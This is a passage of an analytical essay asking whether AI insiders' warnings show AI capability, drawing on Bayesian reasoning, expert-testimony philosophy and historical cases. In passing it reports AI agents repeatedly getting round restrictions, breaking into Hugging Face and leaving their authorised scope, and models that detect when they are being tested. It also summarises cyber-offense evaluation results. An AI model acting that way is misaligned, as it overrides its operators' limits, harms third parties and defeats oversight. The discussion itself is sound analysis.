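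The larger problem is that Nature's editors and Kayser-Bril were mainly worried about governments. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a minister has to choose which bill goes first, and a committee that spends its afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on discrimination in hiring. Lobbyists can also persuade a few officials to delay a deadline or narrow a definition without changing what most voters worry about. To test for that, researchers would have to find out who met the officials, what they asked for, and how the law changed from draft to draft.

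## Whether the alarm of insiders is evidence of what AI can do

Some people who doubt that AI will kill everyone still find the warnings hard to ignore. They think that if the people who build a technology are frightened of it, it must be powerful, even if the fears are exaggerated. Their inference has four links:

1. Insiders say they are alarmed.
2. They believe what they say.
3. Their belief rests on knowledge that outsiders lack.
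4. So AI is more capable than outsiders think.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put this argument most plainly in 2025, with a question from Dario Amodei: "What if they're right?" Axios had counted at least ten people who quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology's power. It argued that one or two could be "nutty outliers", but that similar warnings from several executives at several companies were harder to dismiss. It added that an even larger number of AI enthusiasts expected much the same technology.

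The question is a good reason to investigate, but anyone with a frightening story could ask it. Nobody disputes that insiders say they are alarmed, and the argument over whether their alarm is marketing was mostly about whether they mean it. Much less attention has gone to whether their belief rests on special knowledge, though without such knowledge we can't infer from their alarm what AI can do.

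### What a warning is worth

When a used-car dealer says a car is reliable, economists call this cheap talk, because the statement costs him nothing whether or not it is true. An offer to pay for all repairs for three years is a costly signal, because it would be too expensive for a dealer who knew the car was bad. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker has no reason to mislead you, as when a stranger tells you the road ahead is closed.

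The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, you multiply your earlier odds by the ratio:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is very capable. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If AI is very capable, there is an 80% chance that an insider issues a warning. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because some insiders would worry anyway and others would see an advantage in sounding worried. In 1,000 such situations, AI is very capable in 300, and an insider warns in 240 of those. It isn't very capable in the other 700, and an insider warns in 420 of those. AI is therefore very capable in 240 of the 660 situations with a warning, so a warning should raise the outsider's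 estimate from 30% to about 36%.

A costly act, such as giving up a fortune to leave, is rarer but gives an outsider stronger evidence. Suppose its probability is 0.3 if AI is very capable and 0.05 if it isn't. It then happens in 90 of the 300 situations where AI is very capable and 35 of the 700 where it isn't, so seeing it raises the chance that AI is very capable from 30% to 90 in 125, or 72%.

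| What the outsider sees | Probability if AI is very capable | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that AI is very capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 36% |
| No warning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| A costly act | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 72% |
| No costly act | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 24% |

With these numbers, silence from insiders would change the outsider's estimate more than a warning does, because insiders usually warn in either case. If a resignation raises the estimate, a decision to stay must lower it. The ten departures Axios reported are therefore weak evidence until we know how many people with the same worries or the same access stayed.

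### What the acts cost

Geoffrey Hinton gave up a prestigious job when he left Google in 2023, but he probably had little need of it. He was 75, he said it was also time to retire, and Google had paid $44 million for his small company ten years earlier. The greater sacrifice was arguably to his pride, since he told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work. He also said that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

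Jacob Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees have to stay for six before their stock vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. Nobody has published the value of the stock he gave up, but it could be large. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* reports estimates that Anthropic's planned share listing might value the company at about $2 trillion. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested.

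Coxon could have avoided the cost by waiting two months. Someone who believed in Anthropic's future and had no fear of it would surely have waited, but the money would matter less to someone who expected everyone to be dead by 2030. His departure is therefore a fairly good sign that he is sincere, though not a perfect one, because he still owns equity in OpenAI, and reactions to his warning could raise or lower its value.

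Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, took a different risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused.

Companies have taken costly steps too. OpenAI says it paused one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September after its agents had again got round restrictions. OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

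These steps delayed OpenAI and probably lost it sales while its competitors kept working, though nobody outside the company can say how much. But The Standard reports that OpenAI still launched other models in September, as did Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI, said the companies' idea of slowing down was "don't speed up a lot", and that they "could just stop unilaterally".

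OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to be careful. Its agents had already broken into another company, and a second attack on that scale could have brought lawsuits and new laws. But those reasons are also evidence of what the model can do. A weak model that ignores its instructions is mostly a nuisance, and developers have released plenty of chatbots that did. A company has to hold a model back only if the model could do real damage. The pauses and the shelved release are therefore better evidence that present AI is good at things like hacking than any resignation is, though they are hardly evidence about extinction.

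Sam Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 is harder to interpret. He gave safety concerns as the main reason, and Globes reports an estimate that the listing would have raised at least $60 billion. But Globes also says he may only have announced a delay that the company had planned anyway, and OpenAI could still list later.

The people who gave video testimonies to Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, in 2026 risked less. They said that their companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, so current employees may lose something by speaking. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI, for instance, said on camera that the developers were racing "kind of blindfolded". That takes more nerve than an anonymous remark but much less than giving up a job. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told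 viewers to distrust what she said because the company pays her.

Together, these acts make it hard to believe the alarm is mostly pretence, but a person can be completely sincere without knowing anything the rest of us don't.

### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Insiders have some private knowledge. They use models months before the public does, and some models, like the main one in the July attack, are never meant for the public. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon wrote in his thread that he and his colleagues had seen AI's progress first-hand and that it wasn't slowing down. He also told Axios that it is "just a daily fact" of the work that models detect when someone is testing them.

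But when CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which anyone can read about. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) comments that he could have made up the same story without inside knowledge. Ball adds that nobody seems curious about how Evan Hubinger arrived at his 10% figure. Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that his worry was about the future.

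Outsiders shouldn't count the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo told Reuters, whose report The Standard carried, that many former colleagues had contacted him privately with their concerns since the Hugging Face attack. Those conversations are good evidence that his colleagues are sincere, since nobody was selling anything. But if their fear comes from the attack, an outsider who has read the investigators' report already knows most of their reason for alarm. The same is true if it comes from the public results on how long a task AI can complete. Someone who has already considered this evidence should change their view less in response to a warning than someone who hasn't.

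Coxon and Hubinger fear future models rather than present ones, so their alarm is better evidence that AI will soon be very capable than that it already is. Working at an AI company helps people make that forecast, but not as much as it helps them describe a model that already exists.

### Fear that comes before the evidence

People who expect superintelligence are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. If they were already worried when they joined, their worry is evidence of who these companies attract, not of anything they saw there.

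This can greatly change the result of the earlier example. Suppose that only frightened insiders take the costly step, and that 40% of them do. To get the probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, 75% of insiders must be frightened if AI is very capable, and 12.5% if it isn't. Now suppose that half of all insiders would be frightened even if AI weren't very capable, because of what they believed when they arrived. The probability that an insider takes the step if AI isn't very capable then rises from 0.05 to 0.2, and the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. The outsider's estimate goes up from 30% to only 39%, even though the step is just as costly and the person just as sincere.

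Selection may also make the staff of AI companies less frightened than a random sample of people who understand the technology. People who think that nobody should build superintelligence mostly refuse to work for these companies, and some employees who come to think so leave.

Philip Ball goes further and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable on this subject. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But he writes in Prospect that the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men who create technology nobody else can understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it themselves. If so, they would overestimate AI whether they were hopeful or afraid. As a hopeful example, Ball cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so has dismayed people who develop drugs.

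Ball's argument undermines Axios' point that optimists and pessimists in the industry corroborate each other by expecting similar technology. If everyone in the industry overestimates AI, the two groups would still agree, because their hopes and fears would come from the same mistake.

Ball doesn't show that outsiders do better, though. Some confident outsiders have badly underestimated AI. In 2025, for example, Brookings saw no evidence that agents could soon match an ordinary research technician. So we should discount insiders' general impressions of AI's power and give more weight to their specific claims, which others can check.

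A change of mind is also stronger evidence than a long-held belief. Selection can explain why people who were worried when they joined are worried now, but not why someone who wasn't worried became so. Hinton reported such a change, as did Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, in September 2026. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Clark wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. That is much milder than Coxon's thread, but it may be stronger evidence. Clark could still have picked up the worry from his colleagues, and the same doubt applies to every warning after the first.

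### Why the tenth warning adds little

If ten insiders gave independent warnings, each with the likelihood ratio of 1.33 from the earlier example, the outsider's estimate would rise from 30% to about 88%. It would rise only to 36% if nine of them were just repeating the first.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when an extra opinion counts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide between experts who disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru is usually right, so that every follower is usually right too, their agreement adds nothing, because they would have agreed with him just as readily if he were wrong. For a second person's warning to count, this must be true:

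P(second warns, if the first has warned and AI is very capable) > P(second warns, if the first has warned and AI isn't very capable)

The second warning can be ignored if the second person was equally likely to join in whether the first person was right or wrong. Goldman stresses that this can be true even of someone who isn't a blind follower. A person who joins in only 40% of the time adds nothing if the figure is 40% in both cases.

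In practice the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. Suppose that once nine colleagues have spoken, a tenth does so with probability 0.9 if AI is very capable and 0.85 if it isn't (these numbers are also invented). Hearing from the tenth would then raise an estimate of 36% to about 37%.

AI researchers seem more likely than most experts to influence one another. Zershaaneh Qureshi presents the work of Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has gone to parties and conferences in Silicon Valley's AI subcultures to find out why people build something they fear. People who share an employer, friends and reading can easily come to share a forecast. Palisade's collection of testimonies also started from its own contacts. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative, that most of the people who agreed to take part had something to say, and that it over-represents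 safety teams. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and published 12 of them.

Goldman describes two ways agreement can still add evidence. The second person may have reached the belief separately, like another eyewitness, or they may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked hard for flaws and found none. The Next Web reported that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, which could be agreement of the second kind. Hubinger leads alignment research while Coxon worked on pretraining, and Hubinger gave a later date than Coxon did, so he wasn't simply repeating Coxon's thread. Clark's post is closer to the first kind, because he published it a few hours before Coxon resigned and can't have been reacting to the resignation. But all three work or have worked at the same two companies, so their warnings don't count as three independent ones.

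### Goldman's five tests

Agreement is only one of the five kinds of evidence that Goldman thinks a layperson can use to choose between experts. The full list is:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- whether other experts agree with them;
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

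Laypeople usually can't judge an expert's argument directly, because too much of it depends on technical claims. But Goldman thinks they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, as long as they don't mistake polish for knowledge. The alarmed insiders have mixed results on this test. Their argument that people could lose control of AI has become more detailed, and they can now cite a real incident, but they still explain poorly how everyone would die.

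Experts' qualifications don't settle much. Ball quotes the American senator Bernie Sanders, who told the BBC that anyone would have to be a "moron" not to listen when experts such as Hinton, a Nobel laureate, raise this alarm. But Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear is nonsense, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton. Neither prize was for predicting the effects of technology on society. Mizrahi asks more generally, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, why an expert's judgement should count as evidence at all. A reasonable answer is that it counts in fields where experts have a record of being right, and they have no such record in forecasting extinction.

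To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. As with tobacco, money usually leads people to play down a product's faults, so insiders' warnings against their own product carry some weight. Goldman also warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to win funding, and that outsiders find this hard to detect. AI safety researchers have such an incentive, since few people would fund their work if they thought AI was harmless.

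Goldman thinks track records may be the best test of an expert. A layperson in 2000 can't check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone in the right place on that day can. Outsiders can check insiders' claims about an unreleased AI model much sooner, by trying the model once it comes out. Nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction in this way, which is a good reason to treat insiders' alarm mainly as evidence of what AI can do and only secondarily as evidence that it could cause extinction.

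*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better judgements in this way. In this case, the tests do at least rule out believing the insiders just because there are many of them, or ignoring them just because companies pay them.

### What a survey of experts adds

The people who give public warnings are a small and unusual group, so it helps to survey a wider group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science,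 technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

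The most worried group also expected the most from existing methods, so alarm does go along with a high opinion of AI. But the people in industry, who build AI systems, expected the least and were the most likely to call the risks overstated. If building AI were enough to reveal hidden capabilities, we would expect the opposite. This finding also counts against Ball's claim that the industry as a whole leads people to overestimate AI. Whether a person works on safety seems to matter more in this survey.

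These comparisons are fragile. The survey included only about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, and most of the industry group may never have worked for a frontier developer. Field found most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that also funded the survey. The answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and he accepts that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to agree, only about 42% of everyone he emailed would agree. The published answers are also more mixed than the 77% suggests. Since 43% of respondents agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth must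 have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve concern and still be exaggerated.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Only 21% of participants knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, if people study these ideas because they are already worried. Field gave each participant a short passage to read, and the passages arguing that AI is dangerous barely changed anyone's views. That is some evidence against his explanation, although reading for under five minutes is a weak test.

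### Whether concern grows with seniority

If insiders worry more the more senior they are, that would support the idea that the worry comes from knowledge, because senior people see results from more teams and know what the company plans to build next. Samuel Marks says that more senior people are more worried. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints a post in which Coxon, a fairly junior researcher, reported fear among the people above him.

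Some senior people have voiced concern publicly. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that "no one is prepared" for machine intelligence to keep rising so quickly. That makes it hard to dismiss the alarm as a fashion among young employees, but it doesn't show that concern grows with seniority, and nobody has published a survey of frontier developers' staff by rank.

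Even if the pattern is real, it could have other causes. The most senior people often joined when the company was small and only true believers wanted to work there, so their rank may mostly reflect when they arrived. A chief scientist can also say alarming things in public with less fear for his job than a new employee. And companies sometimes appoint people who are already worried. Paul Christiano had spent years on alignment before he joined OpenAI's board, so his appointment made its leadership more worried without anybody there learning anything new. (He did say that he "now" sees a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term, so his own view may have changed too.)

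The pattern also doesn't hold across the industry. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and LeCun have held some of its most senior jobs, and neither is persuaded by the fears of extinction. To separate the effect of inside knowledge from the effect of who joins and who gets promoted, someone would have to ask the same employees about their fears when they join and again after each promotion. If the fears grew as people gained access to more information, even among those who had joined as sceptics, that would be good evidence that they had learned something alarming.

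### Whether alarm can show capability without making extinction likely

A person can consistently think that extinction is far-fetched and that the alarm shows how capable AI is. The case for extinction also requires that AI escapes human control and then kills everyone, and someone can reject either of those claims and still think AI is extraordinarily powerful. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, comes close to this position. Axios quotes him calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but he is optimistic because he thinks the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally to prevent a catastrophe.

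But people who take this position accept the first premise, that AI becomes powerful enough to overcome humanity, or at least consider it more likely. Anyone who raises that probability has to raise their estimate of extinction too, unless they lower the probability of another premise. Suppose the costly act in the example moved someone's probability for the first premise from 30% to 72%. If they give a 50% chance that such an AI escapes and a 2% chance that it then kills everyone, their estimate of extinction rises from 0.3% to 0.72%. They can still call extinction far-fetched, but they now think it more than twice as likely.

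They also need a reason to trust insiders about what AI can do but not about what it will do to us. They have a fairly good one if they reject the third premise, because working with unreleased models teaches people about the models but not about how an AI would reach the last survivors on a remote island. The second premise is harder to reject on these grounds, because Hubinger and Marks work on keeping AI under control. Anyone who thinks insiders fear extinction only because they overestimate AI can't also use that fear as evidence of how capable AI is.

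## How earlier warnings by a technology's makers turned out

Goldman thought a track record might be the best test of an expert. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but people have warned about their own inventions before, and some of those warnings are old enough to judge. Physicists feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and biologists feared the microbes they were learning to make. OpenAI held back a language model in 2019, and Anthropic held back another in April 2026. For each case, it helps to ask what the makers feared, how much they knew, what they sacrificed by warning others, how anyone checked the warning, and what happened next.

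### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to make more fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled that they decided they would need experiments to be sure it couldn't happen.

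Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, studied the idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and found it "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), he said he was completely certain it would not happen by the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. His main worry that day was that a part he had helped design would fail. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his certainty rested on theory.

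Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946:

1. The fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. It loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air.
2. Since nobody knew the rate of fusion, they deliberately set it too high. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and that each fusion releases as much energy as possible.
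3. Even so, the air always loses more energy than it gains. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, is in the thousands at lower temperatures and never falls below about 1.6, which it reaches at more than 100 billion degrees.
4. To start the fire, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to that sort of temperature, because fast particles would escape from a smaller one. That would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

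Teller's group deliberately overestimated fusion, and their safety factor was as low as 1.6 only at temperatures no bomb could produce in so much air. If they had instead underestimated fusion by as much as bomb designers did in 1954, they would have had no safety margin. The designers expected an American hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it wouldn't react.

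They still allowed for a remote possibility that the air would burn in some more complicated way. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes that they also called for further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory did that work in the early 1950s with a purpose-built accelerator. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed, and that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements mattered.

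Popular versions of the story often include a probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe replied that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. No record survives of how anyone arrived at it, which is also true of many estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of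 his quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

The physicists' warning was secret, so it can't have been a sales pitch, and it took them little more than some time. Teller was right that an atomic bomb could trigger fusion in a suitable fuel, though not in the air, and in 1952 the first full hydrogen bomb test destroyed a Pacific island. His fear was therefore a good sign of how powerful the technology was, even though it was wrong about what the bomb would do to the atmosphere.

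### The biologists who stopped work

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria. A scientist at another laboratory called to warn him that this was extremely dangerous, because the bacteria might spread cancer among people. Berg told Discover that he was annoyed at first and said "go to hell" to the caller, but then realised he couldn't be completely sure the experiment was safe.

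In July 1974 Berg and other American scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that everyone complied, though many scientists disliked the request. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers, officials and reporters. The biologists had very little data, but they feared that harmless microbes might become dangerous if given genes for toxins, cancer or resistance to antibiotics. The conference decided that the work could resume under strict rules, though some well-known participants objected.

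Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped organise the conference, later concluded that the people who had seen no risk were right. By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the experiments were less unnatural than they had seemed.

The early part of that record doesn't show much, because strict containment might have prevented accidents. The later part is better evidence, because governments gradually relaxed the rules until most of the experiments were unregulated and some schools taught them, and there was still no documented harm. If the microbes had been as dangerous as people feared, relaxing the rules should have exposed the danger.

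Berg still thought the precautions had been worthwhile, but mainly for political reasons. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), he argues that the scientists won the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves, even though this considerably hindered their own research. He and Singer add that the United States avoided restrictive national laws and could loosen its initially strict rules as knowledge grew.

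These claims are harder to check than the safety record. Berg and Singer's admission that the fear was excessive is credible because it slightly embarrasses them, but the claim that their conference was a success flatters them. The scientists' own alarm had also helped create the public fear that made restrictive laws possible. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. That argument is close to Amba Kak's complaint about AI executives.

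The biologists did recognise that recombinant DNA was powerful. It came to dominate research in biology, and Berg and Singer say that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how much it would change. Although the scientists knew the technique better than anyone, they misjudged its danger and expected useful products sooner than they came.

### A model "too dangerous" to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI had built four sizes but released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest had 1,558 million. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. VentureBeat quotes the company as saying that staggered releases would leave time to study the risks and learn from the smaller models.

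In a progress report six months after the announcement, OpenAI (2019) still planned to release the largest model but said it might change that plan if it found evidence of misuse. It released the model that November. By then it had found "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. It admitted it couldn't know about every threat, and that determined people could build a similar model anyway. It also reported that text from larger models was harder to detect, and it expected more misuse once models wrote more reliably.

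Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 because it fits their account of the industry. OpenAI hinted that the model was too dangerous for the public, got a great deal of attention, and released it nine months later without any disaster. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review at the time that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field needed precedents for handling risky research and would have to create them. He later co-founded Anthropic, so people who thought the GPT-2 warning was hype had a reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings too.

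The months without misuse prove little, since hardly anybody outside OpenAI had the full model. The years after its release are a fairer test, and GPT-2 did not prove dangerous then either. The warning was premature but not baseless, because the kinds of misuse that OpenAI described did appear with better models. In 2024 the company reported that several covert propaganda campaigns had used its products. But a warning that may come true of some later model is very hard to prove wrong, which was part of Andreessen's complaint. The warning would have been more useful if OpenAI had said how good a model had to be before the danger became serious.

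Holding GPT-2 back also cost OpenAI little, because it wasn't selling the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would give the model only to a small group of partners in critical industries. It described the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and wanted to give the partners time to prepare. This time outsiders could check the claim almost immediately, because the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had early access. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI wanted to know whether the model was a real advance and wasn't trying to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had been running the same cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model fairly with earlier ones.

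The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from its predecessors. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of those at expert level, but it wasn't much better than other recent models at these isolated tasks. It stood out more in a simulated attack on a company's network, where it had to carry out 32 steps in the right order. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

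AISI tested a newer version in May. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two equally good models would fairly often differ by at least three successes. Completing the second attack at all is therefore better evidence of improvement than the rise from three to six successes on the first.

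Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, says the April results support Anthropic's claims about finding security flaws. But Quinn, a technology journalist, thinks it is still unclear whether the model is a fundamental threat, because AISI couldn't tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. The simulated networks had no security monitoring and nobody defending them.

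Both readings seem right because they concern different questions. The tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at attacking software, but they don't establish that a general release would have been a disaster, which also depends on how good the defences are and who else has a similar model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trend AISI had expected, so holding back Mythos Preview could have given defenders only limited time. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with real defences, which makes Anthropic's general worry look reasonable, though Mythos Preview was not involved.

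A success rate also depends on the budget. Willison cites the writer Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more AISI spent on running it. A criminal with little money might get less out of it than AISI did, and a government might get more.

Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting the model but gained publicity and the attention of large companies, and nobody outside the company can say whether those gains were worth more than the lost sales.

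### What the makers got right

| Warning | Was the technology powerful? | Did the feared harm follow? | What settled it, as far as anything did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air would burn | Yes | No | Calculation, then measurement |
| New microbes would escape and cause disease | Yes | No documented case | Millions of experiments |
| People would misuse GPT-2 | Somewhat | Not on any notable scale | Releasing it |
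| People would misuse Mythos Preview | Yes, in tests without defenders | Unclear | Tests by a government body, for ability only |

In these cases the makers judged what they had built more accurately than its effects on the world. Makers can see what a new tool does in the laboratory, but the harm depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as how air loses heat, how microbes live in the gut and how well a company guards its network. The pattern gives some support to people who take insiders' alarm as a sign of capability but doubt the predictions of extinction.

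This history gives less support to the idea that we should believe the people who sacrifice the most. The biologists gave up more than the others by stopping their own experiments and later accepting strict rules, and they were wrong about the danger. Their sacrifice showed that they meant what they said, as Coxon's resignation did, but they had no data to judge whether the fear was justified.

Outside testing made the biggest difference for Mythos Preview. Without it, the public would have had to rely on Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities, and the argument would have been about motives, as it mostly was with GPT-2. But settling whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere didn't require outsiders. Bethe and Teller worked on the Manhattan Project, and their answer was sound because they understood the physics well and chose assumptions that overstated the danger. Settling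 a warning seems to require a test or theory that could show it to be wrong. Independent testers are most useful when the makers also have a product to sell.

These four cases can't show how often makers' warnings come true. People remember them partly because the technologies became important. If an engineer once warned about a machine that never worked, hardly anyone would write about it now, so famous cases tend to make alarm look like a good sign of capability. The list also leaves out makers who gave no warning about products that turned out to be harmful, such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

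Even four cases drawn at random would be too few to estimate how often such warnings are followed by disaster. If one in ten were, there would still be a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that four in a row were not. Four harmless outcomes are compatible with a true disaster rate as high as about 50%.

### The warnings nobody could look back on

Only survivors can look back on a warning of extinction, which distorts the record. Suppose physicists on 1,000 planets each test a bomb that has a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. About 100 planets burn, and people on the other 900 can say that such fears have always proved groundless. If the bomb were safe, people on all 1,000 planets could say the same. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive is any evidence of safety, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it would be if the victims could report back.

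The problem that a disaster could leave nobody to record it applies fully only to the fear of igniting the atmosphere. Spam, hacked companies and most epidemics leave plenty of witnesses, so the lack of disasters after Asilomar and GPT-2 is evidence about those particular fears, but not about a danger that would kill everybody.

Survivors can still learn from smaller disasters. If a technology were likely to kill everyone, we would usually expect it to kill many people first, or at least come close. The attack on Hugging Face may be a mild example for AI. But some dangers have no smaller version. If air could sustain a fire, it would burn the first time anyone lit it, with no smaller fire beforehand as a warning. Soares and Yudkowsky think superintelligence is more like that, while Ng expects it to be more like aviation.

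The Oak Ridge measurements don't depend on anyone having survived Trinity. Nitrogen would have been just as hard to fuse in the accelerator before the test, and physicists could have measured this safely with a beam of nuclei and a small target. Kovarik and colleagues warned that there may be no comparably safe way to test a superintelligence.

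## What investors and the public concluded from the warnings

Nobody has a safe way to test a superintelligence, so one alternative is to look at what people with money at stake believe. Share prices might be more trustworthy than essays, since investors who misjudge AI lose money. September 2026 came close to being a natural experiment, in which events create the conditions a researcher would otherwise have to arrange, because investors heard that AI could kill everyone four days before they heard that it might advance more slowly.

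| Date in 2026 | Event |
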